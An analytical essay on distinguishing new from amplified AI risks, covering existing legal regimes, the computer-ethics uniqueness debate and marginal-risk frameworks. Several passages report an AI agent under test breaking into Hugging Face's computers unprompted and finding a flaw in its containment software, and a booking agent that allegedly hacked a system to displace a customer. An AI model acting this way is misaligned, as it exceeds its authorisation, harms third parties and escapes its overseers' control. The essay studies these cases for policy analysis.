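# New and Amplified AI Risks: How to Tell Them Apart and What the Difference Means for Regulation

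## The question and the law it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to harms that people have known for centuries and to harms that may have no real precedent. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write his letters commits an old offence more easily, so the risk is amplified. A risk is new when no earlier case gives adequate guidance. Lawmakers, companies and courts care about the difference because it often determines, or seems to determine, whether existing law is enough.

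People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which description fits. In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told it to. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made a narrower claim, that the intrusion differed from earlier ones "in one important way" because an AI system drove it from start to finish. The computer-security expert Bruce Schneier saw a much older kind of event in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against computer intrusion, and how the event differed from the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that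 spread out of control across the internet in 1988.

Each description suggests a different legal response. If the intrusion was an old crime, prosecutors and courts can apply existing law, but if it was unprecedented, legislators need to write new law. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the law professor Klonick (2026), describes a bill that two members of Congress announced the day after OpenAI's statement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

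### Harm, risk and novelty

A harm is damage that someone suffers, such as a pensioner's loss of savings to a fraudster. A risk is the possibility of a harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A bank's customers face a risk of fraud even in a year when no fraudster reaches them.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or accounts, with little human direction of each step. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a small example from Australia, where a user asked his agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Because no sharp line divides agents from other software, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on how complex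 a system's goals are, how open-ended its surroundings are, how much it plans for itself, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. A chatbot that suggests hacking tactics scores low on direct action, since a human decides which ones to try. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion scores high on all four factors. Direct action probably matters most legally, because it can remove the human decision that a court would normally examine.

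An amplified risk is the risk of a harm that existed before AI but that AI makes more frequent, cheaper, faster or larger. For example, a swindler who once wrote to ten people by hand can now send ten thousand tailored letters with a language model.

A new risk is one without an adequate precedent. Almost any risk resembles an earlier one, so the definition depends on what counts as adequate. A risk may be new in the harm itself, the way the harm comes about, or the legal question it raises. When an AI agent under test breaks into a stranger's computers without being told to, the harm is decades old, but the way it comes about is arguably new. The legal question may also be new if the law has always required a human intruder.

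One technology can raise both new and amplified risks. Toner and colleagues expected AI agents to help scammers, worsen existing privacy problems, and create new difficulties in deciding who is responsible when an agent does damage. A useful answer to whether AI is a new risk therefore has to specify the harm and which part of it has changed.

### What existing law requires

An existing regime is a body of law that applies whatever the technology. Five of them often come up in disputes about AI. Their details differ between countries, but each has a recognisable core set of things that someone must show before anyone is responsible.

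**Consumer protection law** forbids businesses to mislead their customers or treat them unfairly. The authority or customer who brings the case must identify such a practice, for example a false promise about safety, but often doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He also claims public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public at large. These are allegations, and OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory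 has found. The deception claim depends on what the company said and did, so a court could decide it without asking what the agent "intended".

**Data protection.** The duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation calls that party the controller. A controller needs a lawful ground for using the data, must keep the data secure and must usually report a breach to the regulator. It can fail in these duties without intending a leak and before anyone loses money. The victim of an intrusion may therefore have duties of its own. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had to work out whether the agent had reached customers' or partners' data, and it promised to contact them where required.

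**Product liability.** A producer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but under strict liability doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. Axios reports that an EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software from December 2026. Elsewhere, it is still unclear whether product liability covers AI models at all. The Next Web, a technology news site, lists as unsettled whether an AI model is a product, a service or something else. Product liability also fits badly when nobody has bought or received anything, as with a model that its developer is still testing in-house.

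**Negligence** law requires people and companies to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others. A claimant must show that the defendant failed to take that care and that foreseeable harm resulted. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that a dispute over an escaped agent would centre on the precautions the developer took when it created, tested or deployed the system. Negligence is harder to prove with AI because standards of careful practice are still forming and outsiders can seldom see why a model acted as it did. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that opacity need not defeat a claim, because a court may infer fault from the mere fact that a driverless car ran a red light. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that foreseeability should be easier to prove now that incidents involving rogue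 AI have begun to happen. A new risk can therefore become foreseeable in law once it has caused harm, though the first victims may go uncompensated.

**Computer-crime law** usually requires intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarises it, forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access (Mishcon de Reya, *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, 2026).

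Where a person directs an agent, a court can look to that person. In August 2026 a US appeals court considered the shopping agents that the AI company Perplexity offers for use on Amazon's website. The court reasoned that the user who gives the agent its task is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Hugging Face case has no such user. Above the Law, a legal news site, argued that the models were trying to get in on purpose and that the statute requires only purpose. The software developer Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, replied that the intent has to belong to a defendant, and a model is not a legal person. Voss is not a lawyer, but Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), who are, also treat a company's exposure under the act as an open question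 in *AI Gone Rogue*. The need for a defendant with intent also gives one answer to Schneier's question about the Morris worm, since Robert Morris released his program himself.

Mishcon de Reya see a possible legal gap here, meaning a case that a rule's purpose covers but its wording or requirements do not. Parliament wrote the 1990 act to stop people from breaking into computers, at a time when only people could decide to do so. The act leaves open whether carelessly releasing a system that breaks into computers should also be an offence.

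### Liability and prior regulation

Most of the law above works through liability, a duty to pay or answer for harm after it has happened. Liability can depend on fault, as in negligence, or it can be strict, so that even a careful defendant pays. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks American law already has a suitable strict rule, the one for ultrahazardous activities. Blasting with explosives is a standard example because it stays dangerous however carefully people do it. Calo doubts that courts would extend strict liability to AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. If he is right, victims would have to sue for negligence, which is harder to prove.

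Prior regulation consists of duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, reporting or approval. After the July intrusion, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, called for mandatory independent safety testing and disclosure of security incidents (Fortune, 2026). In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for rules that apply earlier, during development and testing. They argue that safeguards at release would have come too late to prevent that summer's incidents, because the models involved had not yet been released to the public.

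The two kinds of law partly overlap. Data-protection law already imposes duties that apply before harm occurs, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to test its systems beforehand. Still, a proposal for "new law" may mean a new right to compensation or a new duty to seek approval, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

### Two possible mistakes

A legislature that mistakes an old risk for a new one may pass a law that duplicates existing law or addresses the wrong problem. Klonick suspects the Kill Switch bill does both. A kind of off-switch already existed, since the US government had used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. And a switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, whereas she blames a company for disabling its own safeguards and building its test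 environment badly. Bad rules are also hard to remove once people have adapted to them, and her example is the law behind cookie notices on websites.

Her diagnosis came barely a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and it is more confident than the early facts allowed. OpenAI admitted that it had switched off some safeguards, but its models also found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. Poor containment and unusual capability can both be part of the explanation. The worry about misdirected law still stands, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) supports it with the history of the Morris worm. The lasting response to the worm, the paper says, was an emergency response team and years of work to build trust between such teams. It warns that a reflexive ban on categories of AI experiment could hold back progress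 without making anyone safer.

The opposite mistake is to take a new risk for an old one and assume that some existing rule must cover it. Victims may then find that none does. eNCA quotes law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. In a later article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to make AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Hugging Face could still have tried a negligence claim, with uncertain prospects, but it chose not to sue, so the next victim will face the same uncertainty. Voss asks what happens if that victim is a hospital.

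Both mistakes are easier to make when people treat "new" and "needs a new law" as one claim. A group of US state attorneys general treated them separately in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They called OpenAI's misconduct "unprecedented" but said it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes already in force. Klonick, by contrast, thinks the July intrusion was the work of an ordinary firm cutting corners, but she wants new rules on incident reporting, independent audits and liability to third parties because most existing and proposed AI regulation does not cover what laboratories do internally.

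In August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke of a "new kind of technology risk" and said that US law had to change. By September, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026), he thought existing cyber laws were likely to be sufficient. A person can change his mind about the law in this way without changing it about the risk, because the need for a new law depends on what the existing rules require and whether a victim or a prosecutor could prove a violation. Whether the risk is new depends on what happened and what came before it.

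## What it can mean for a risk to be new

A person who calls an AI risk new may mean that nobody suffered the harm before AI, or that a familiar harm now has a new actor, means or victim. Sometimes AI has only amplified an existing risk. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. A tenfold rise in fraud reports would suggest that fraud has grown, but not that the harm, actor, means or victim is new.

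### New harms, new routes and larger amounts

Convincing examples of wholly new harms are rare. One candidate is emotional entanglement with an AI system, which appears in the volume on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text or images) of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Suppose a man talks to the same chatbot every evening for two years, and its maker then replaces it with a version that behaves like a stranger. Nobody could lose a companion in quite this way before chatbots, but his loss is also a kind of grief, which is not new. Whether the harm counts as new depends on how generally one describes it, and the same difficulty arises in almost every argument about novelty.

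Familiar harms that come about in a new way are easier to find. In the July intrusion into Hugging Face, the actor was new, since no person had ordered the break-in. The means can also be new. *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes how attackers can trick a machine-learning system by feeding it slightly distorted data. Software companies normally catalogue security flaws and patch them one by one, but here the weakness may lie in how the model learned its task, so there may be no faulty line of code to patch. The resulting harm can still be familiar, such as a stranger getting through a door controlled by a face-recognition system.

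The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, as an example of a harm that AI only makes larger. His 2025 article in The Regulatory Review, *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, puts them on a continuum with older misinformation tactics. Deepfakes are more convincing and easier to make, but people were doctoring photographs long before AI.

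Frazier also gives an example that is hard to classify. AI systems can infer facts that a person never disclosed, such as a pregnancy from her purchases or depression from the way she writes. This could be called amplification, since an observant shopkeeper might have guessed too, or a new route, since a company learns the secret without anyone revealing it. Frazier goes further and describes the inference as creating new personal data. A system may predict an illness before the person knows of it, and nobody can consent to sharing a fact she doesn't know. Even so, he concedes that reasonable people might see only an intensification of existing privacy problems.

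"New route" seems the best description. Exposing private matters is a familiar harm, but asking people for consent when a company collects their data no longer prevents it.

### Moor's policy vacuums

Philosophers had much the same dispute about computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, it began in the 1970s at Old Dominion University. Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics there, noticed that computers often complicated the problems in his course and sometimes seemed to create wholly new ones. His colleague Deborah Johnson agreed that computers gave old problems a "new twist" but disagreed that they created wholly new ones. Maner later argued his side in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996), and Johnson argued hers in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (2001).

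*What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), by the philosopher James Moor, gives an influential third account. It argues that computers give people new capabilities, and so new choices. Sometimes no policy covers those choices, or the existing policies seem inadequate, which Moor called a policy vacuum. Often there is also a conceptual muddle, because people don't know what kind of thing they are dealing with. His example is the computer program. Copyright should protect a program if it is the expression of an idea, and patent law should protect it if it is a process. If it is more like an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it. Lawmakers have to settle what a program is before they extend any rule to it. The present uncertainty over whether an AI model is a product or a service is a muddle of the same kind.

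Moor did not think that every wrong involving a computer is of this kind. When a burglar steals computers from an office, it is incidental that the stolen goods are computers, and everyone knows that the rule against theft applies.

Moor expects many vacuums because computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical operations in between. People will therefore use them almost everywhere, he argues, and this use will transform institutions and leave vacuums behind. The prediction about use has proved correct. The final step needs more support, because a transformed institution may still fall under a rule written in general terms. Moor's best evidence is the US presidential election of 1984, when television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half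 the states. A rule that officials must count votes accurately did not help, because the problem had shifted from how well computers count votes to what makes an election fair.

A policy vacuum is a gap in the rules, however, and it can close while the technology and the harm stay the same. Johnson recalls that when computers were first developed, no formal policy or law prohibited access to the information on a mainframe. Later laws did, but reading a colleague's files was still the same act. Maner adds that some disputes may arise because existing policies clash, and adding another policy won't help with those. Moor's test is therefore good at finding places where people lack guidance, but it can't establish that a harm has no precedent.

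### Maner's argument from missing analogies

Maner wanted to show something stronger, that computers create moral problems found nowhere else. He counts a problem as unique if it meets three conditions:

- Computer technology plays a primary and essential part in it.
- It exploits some unique property of that technology.
- It would not have arisen without that essential involvement.

To show that computers are essential to a problem, he argues that the problem has no "satisfactory" analogy without a computer. A satisfactory analogy has to involve some other machine and let moral intuitions transfer readily from the familiar case to the new one.

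His first example is a hospital in Washington, D.C., whose computer system broke down on 19 September 1989. The system tracked dates by counting the days since 1 January 1900, and it stored the count in a 16-bit word, which could hold no number larger than 32,767. That day the count reached 32,768 and overflowed. The whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time.

Maner compares this with a car's mechanical odometer. When it passes 99,999.9 kilometres, it also overflows and returns to zero, but the car drives on. He says the comparison would work only if the engine, brakes and wheels stopped working at the same moment. Computer words are so deeply embedded in connected systems that one corrupted word can bring down everything. He knows of no other machine that fails like that, so he concludes that the hospital's failure was unique.

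His weakest premise is that nothing else fails in this way. The odometer is the only comparison he tries, and the north-eastern blackout of November 1965 looks closer. A protective relay at a power station in Ontario was set too low for the load and tripped, and the failure spread until about 30 million people in Canada and the United States had lost electricity. One small part with a fixed limit brought down a tightly connected system without any computer word overflowing.

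Even the odometer is a better analogy than Maner allows. He rejects it because a car keeps running when its odometer rolls over, but that is an engineering difference, and his own definition depends on whether moral intuitions transfer. The relevant ones do. A designer should know the largest number a counter can hold, and a hospital should be able to look after its patients when a machine fails. The greater danger in a hospital means the designer owes more care, but it doesn't call for a new principle.

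The requirement that the analogy involve another machine is also doubtful, because it rules out comparisons with people. That would matter a great deal for AI agents, whose nearest precedent is often an employee or a human intruder. The substitution test, which puts a human in the AI system's place, relies on such comparisons.

Maner's third condition is ambiguous as well. For some of his examples he claims that the problem would not have arisen at all without computers, for others only that it would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form. The looser reading could let in almost any amplified problem, which he didn't want. He had once thought that problems "merely aggravated" by computers deserved special status, but by 1996 he denied it. Yet when he discusses old computer files that nobody can read any more, he grants that losing a culture's records is not unique, since people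 have been destroying libraries for millennia, and then argues that computers increase the risk so much that they transform the issue. On that reasoning a large enough aggravation becomes a transformation, but he gives no rule for deciding how large it must be.

His strongest example is probably copied software. Theft ordinarily seems wrong because the owner loses something, such as a car. That intuition does not apply to copying a program, because the owner still has the original intact. The same is true when a thief copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But a clerk who memorised a secret recipe and sold it also left the owner with the recipe, and Johnson points out that trade secret law is much older than computers.

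Even if a problem lacks a good analogy, people can often apply a general principle to it directly. They can see that a hospital should not endanger its patients through carelessness, for example, without finding an earlier case of integer overflow. Maner infers from the lack of an analogy that people must discover new values and formulate new principles, but this doesn't follow.

### Replies to Maner

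The philosopher Kenneth Himma helps to locate the gap in that last step. The word "unique", as Himma (2007) shows in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, covers several different claims:

- **Meta-ethical.** Some acts involving computers have moral qualities that concepts such as "obligatory", "permissible" and "good" cannot describe. Himma sees little reason to believe this.
- **Normative.** Existing ethical theories cannot resolve some computer problems, and even a perfectly intelligent observer who used only those theories would fail.
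- **Epistemological.** The existing theories may well cover the problem, but people lack the analogies that would show them how to apply the theories.
- **Property.** Computers have some moral property that no other non-living artefact has. Moral standing would be an example, and if an AI system had it, a familiar harm could have a new kind of victim.

Himma classes Maner's argument under the epistemological claim, and the hospital example supports no stronger claim. The distinction also matters in law. A legislature has to supply new principles if existing ones don't cover a case at all, but a court ruling or official guidance may be enough if people merely can't see how existing ones apply. The first few rulings then become the analogies for later cases.

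Herman Tavani, another philosopher, objects to Maner's inference from unique technology to unique moral problems. The abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* says that some issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". Tavani's textbook *Ethics and Technology* distinguishes unique technological features from unique ethical issues and treats it as a fallacy to infer the issues from the features, according to a summary by the lecturer McKinlay (2017), *Introduction to Cyberethics*. One of Tavani's cases is a girl who killed herself after a much older person anonymously posted abuse on her MySpace page. The technology made the abuse easy to commit and hard to trace, but some would say the bullying itself was not new.

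Tavani's objection defeats the inference but doesn't rule out unique moral problems. A defender of Maner could add the premise that the technology's unique property changes something that moral judgement depends on. Anonymity might qualify, since it affects whether anyone can identify and stop the wrongdoer. A language model's method of predicting one word after another would not qualify by itself, because a false accusation hurts its victim in the same way whoever or whatever wrote it.

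Johnson replies that computer problems are "new species of traditional moral issues". She argues that people could not even recognise a problem as a moral one unless it touched something they already value, such as privacy or safety. If human-looking creatures arrived from space and behaved strangely, we could call their behaviour immoral only if it amounted to something like killing or lying. Computers change the "instrumentation" of action, the physical means by which people do things. A person alone in a room can now press a few keys and release a virus that causes havoc for thousands of others, which was impossible before. A company that records every sale could always have done so, but slowly and at great expense. Johnson says that computers created the first possibility and only enhanced the second, which is close to the distinction between a new route and a larger amount.

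Her premise about recognising moral problems is hard to deny, but it would hold for any technology, so it doesn't help us judge how much of the old guidance still works.

Floridi and Sanders (2002) argue this point in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, a survey of the field that distinguishes five positions. On the "no resolution" view, the problems of computer ethics have no solutions and the subject has no foundation. The professional approach reduces the subject to the duties of people who work with computers. They also distinguish Maner's radical approach, Johnson's conservative approach, and their own, which they call innovative.

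They complain that Johnson's metaphor hides the disagreement instead of resolving it, because a new species may be almost identical to its ancestor or so different that it needs separate treatment. They object that none of Maner's examples is uncontroversially unique. They also find a mistake in his logic, because he says that computer ethics needs a domain of its own to be a separate field, and then treats having such a domain as sufficient. A special topic does not necessarily require a special theory either. Abortion is a specific problem of medical ethics, but it may only require people to adapt existing general theories.

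These objections are stronger than the alternative that Floridi and Sanders offer. They hold that computer problems, though not clearly unique, are novel enough to make standard theories such as utilitarianism an inadequate foundation. They propose an "information ethics" in which everything that exists has some minimal moral claim, because everything consists of information. But a problem can be unfamiliar without exposing any fault in existing theories. The hospital's failure mattered because of the patients, and giving the corrupted number a moral claim of its own does not help explain why it mattered.

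Moor later made a more useful criticism of Johnson, in *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998). He wrote that the novelty of the species "sometimes infects the genus". Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because people could not read the rolls. When programmers wanted copyright for programs in machine-readable form, the law had to give up the idea that copyright protects only what humans can read. An old category may therefore have to be changed before it can cover a new case.

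### How close must an analogy be, and who decides?

How close an analogy has to be seems to depend on what someone is trying to decide. The relay and even the odometer are close enough for deciding whether the hospital's programmers were careless, but they are much less helpful for deciding how to test the software. Maner calculates that exhaustively testing a routine that accepts only a name, an address and a phone number would take about 10⁶⁶ cases. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can use physical laws to work out how a wing will behave between the points they have tested. A comparison needs to match in the features that bear on the decision, so a court may find an event familiar even if a safety inspector finds it new.

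Philosophers disagree about which problems are new, and nobody has the authority to settle the question for them. Moor calls the theft of fractions of a cent from bank accounts "an ordinary case of stealing", while Maner puts almost the same scheme on his list of unique problems. In law, somebody does have to decide. Johnson thinks the decision partly makes the facts, since the question of what software is had no right answer beforehand, and policymakers settled it by choosing how to treat software legally. Even e-mail could have been treated in several ways, because people expect different amounts of privacy for a postcard, a letter and a phone call, and each was a plausible model.

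One way to handle the uncertainty is to assign the burden of proof. Stanford HAI reports that Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend the risks of earlier technology "unless proven otherwise". This is a sensible default because it requires anyone who asks for a new framework to show where the old one falls short. Grotto accepts that some gaps exist, and the flaws that nobody can patch are an example. But the presumption leaves open what would count as proof. AI companies are also likely to hold the evidence, and some of them would prefer that the presumption stand.

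### Where lists of AI risks draw the line

Grotto's group addressed its recommendation to NIST, which Congress had asked to develop a voluntary framework for AI risk. NIST's volume on generative AI followed in July 2024. It describes twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" the technology but does not separate the unique risks from the exacerbated ones.

Half of the definitions describe something that generative AI makes easier, using words such as "eased" or "lowered barriers". These six risks, which include offensive hacking, information about weapons and abusive imagery, look like amplified risks. Confabulation, the confident production of false content, looks more like a new way to cause the familiar harm of misleading people. In its withdrawn draft of April 2024, NIST asked for comments on dividing the risks into technical faults, misuse by humans and effects on society, and the final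 version has a similar division in a footnote, but neither division separates new risks from old ones.

A company can use the guide without that information, since it has to manage the risk either way. But a legislator who cited it as a list of twelve new risks would misread it.

NIST comes closest to a criterion in another footnote, which observes that any notion of harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. For biased systems it chooses examples in which someone is worse off than without any AI. Elsewhere it compares AI with traditional software, and generative AI with earlier AI. These baselines can give different answers. Confabulation is new in comparison with a database, which normally returns a stored record or nothing. In comparison with a person who bluffs, it is old. (The idea of marginal risk fixes one particular baseline, namely what people could already do by other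 available means.)

The list also includes only risks with existing evidence, leaving out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. That is reasonable for a practical guide, but it means that a risk without precedent will be among the last to be added. In July 2024, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably have counted as speculative.

Frazier would have regulators give priority to capabilities that cross a threshold by letting malicious actors achieve what was "previously impossible or impractical", a principle he calls "threshold breach". Deepfakes and algorithmic bias fall below his threshold, so existing law can deal with them after modest adjustments. AI help with biological weapons is above it, and so are cyberattacks in which an AI system finds and exploits unknown flaws without human guidance.

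The word "impractical" is the problem. Making the impossible possible is a new capability, but practicality is largely a matter of cost and skill, which can change by degrees. Frazier's leading example depends on this word. States have run biological weapons programmes before, and he worries that people without much scientific training might now manage it too. Deepfakes have also spread an ability that few people used to have, since a convincing fake film once needed a studio. Some other criterion must therefore separate biological weapons from deepfakes, most likely severity. An engineered pathogen could kill a great many people, which is a good reason to regulate biology first, but the size of the harm doesn't make the risk new.

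His treatment of privacy is inconsistent for a similar reason. He argues that rules built on notice and consent "simply cannot address" what AI can infer, but later includes privacy among the problems that existing frameworks can handle with modest changes. NIST's draft treats the same kind of inference as a familiar risk. It cites a case in which online advertisers used non-generative systems to infer a woman's pregnancy before her own family knew. Generative AI might only make such guesses more accurate. Frazier and the draft need not contradict each other, because he compares AI with a time when organisations learned mostly what people told them, while NIST compares generative AI with earlier AI.

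A third criterion is whether the assumptions behind existing AI rules still hold, which Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) ask in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Lawmakers wrote many of those rules for task-specific systems, which predict one defined outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. General-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, have no single task.

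A rule that requires an audit before release is easier to apply to a loan model than to a chatbot. The loan model's developer can hold back some past loans with known outcomes and check the model's predictions against them. No comparable set of correct answers exists for everything people might ask a chatbot, and another company may later alter the model by training it further. Disclosure rules are also harder to apply to chatbots. A New Mexico bill would require developers to reveal the "factors in the data" that produced an output, which makes sense for a credit score but little sense for a chatbot's poem. Responsibility is harder to assign too, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee many of its uses, whereas the developer of a loan model usually knows what the lender will do with it.

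This is the easiest of the three criteria to check, since anyone can read a rule, identify the assumptions behind it and compare them with how the system works. It also doesn't require the harm to be new. Discrimination against job applicants is the same wrong whichever kind of AI causes it, even if the usual audit is much better at detecting it in one kind than in the other.

Wang and colleagues do not say how badly an assumption must fail before a rule needs replacing. They also use "new" in a narrow sense. Their "new areas of legal concern" include copyright, defamation and weapons, which are new mainly in comparison with the concerns raised by task-specific AI. As they point out, these fields have had legal doctrines and experts for decades.

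They also give different advice from Frazier, who wants Congress to control particular capabilities, for example by supervising access to biological design tools. They want most rules to address uses and consequences, with rules based on technical measures such as computing power as a last resort for severe risks. Both they and Frazier accept that something about AI is new, so novelty alone can't determine what a new rule should regulate.

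Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a local schoolteacher has a criminal record. Damage to a reputation is one of the oldest harms in law, but the teacher would still have to find out whom to sue. NIST's list covers this as confabulation, without saying whether the risk is unique or exacerbated. Frazier would presumably class it with misinformation and leave it to existing law. Wang and colleagues would see a problem that task-specific AI seldom raised, because a credit-scoring model, for example, doesn't write about people.

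## When more of the same becomes a different problem

A count of crimes committed with AI can't show how much AI has amplified a risk, because it leaves out what would have happened without AI. Suppose the police find that 1,000 fraudsters used a chatbot last year to write their letters. If 900 of them would have sent letters anyway, AI added only 100 fraudsters, though it may also have made the other 900 fraudsters' letters more convincing.

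### Measuring what AI adds

The usual measure of that difference is marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do by other means, given existing defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers feared that these open models would help terrorists and fraudsters, because a developer cannot take back published weights and usually cannot see what people do with the copies. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much open models add to web search, other older technology and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For example, a model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia already describes it.

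The framework has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that might be. A lone hacker has different resources from a state.
2. **Existing risk.** Work out how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the damage, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
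4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Look for harm that open models add on top of the existing risk and that existing defences don't stop.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how defenders could respond, perhaps by using the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. One was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems and patch what they found. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low.

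The other was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women with cruder techniques. But users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the adapted version, people with no skill could use it on a laptop or a phone. The marginal risk was considerable, and defending against it seemed hard. Neither harm was new, so the framework distinguishes large amplifications from small ones but not new risks from old ones.

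The low result for software flaws assumed, as Kapoor and colleagues stated under the sixth step, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption needed checking again by July 2026, when OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. The incident does not refute the 2024 finding, because those models were not open, but it does make the finding a poor guide to the present.

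Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, each study covering a different kind of misuse, such as phishing, disinformation or biological weapons. Six of the seven were incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself demonstrate an increased risk. It does not demonstrate safety either. They also acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh risks against the benefits of a release, or assess dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore most likely to miss risks without precedent.

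The idea spread quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. When OpenAI prepared to release its own open-weight models that summer, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared its model with closed models and three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what people could already get elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned their own model for misuse but did not do the same to the rivals. A determined criminal might fine-tune those too, so the comparison could understate what was already possible and overstate what the release would add, which is the better error for a safety test to make.

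Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). The framework adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users may later remove a model's safeguards by training it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats the extra risk from open models, compared with closed ones, as an unanswered question, citing Kapoor and colleagues.

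### A rising baseline

Any measure of marginal risk needs a baseline, and the baseline rises as AI spreads. A rule might let a developer release any model that raises the number of successful attacks by no more than 5% over the models already available. Twenty releases in a row could each add the full 5% and pass, leaving attacks about 2.65 times as common as at the start (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). If regulators had instead fixed the baseline before the first release, they would have seen attacks pass double that level at the fifteenth.

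The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this accumulation of risk "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about accumulation. The previous year's report had described a consensus in favour of measuring marginal risk.

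A fixed baseline also has problems. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company that keeps to 2023 standards may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic's policy, as the Forum described it, used both kinds of baseline. The company used the world of 2023 as the baseline for judging a model's dangers before safeguards, but it could reconsider how strong the safeguards had to be if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

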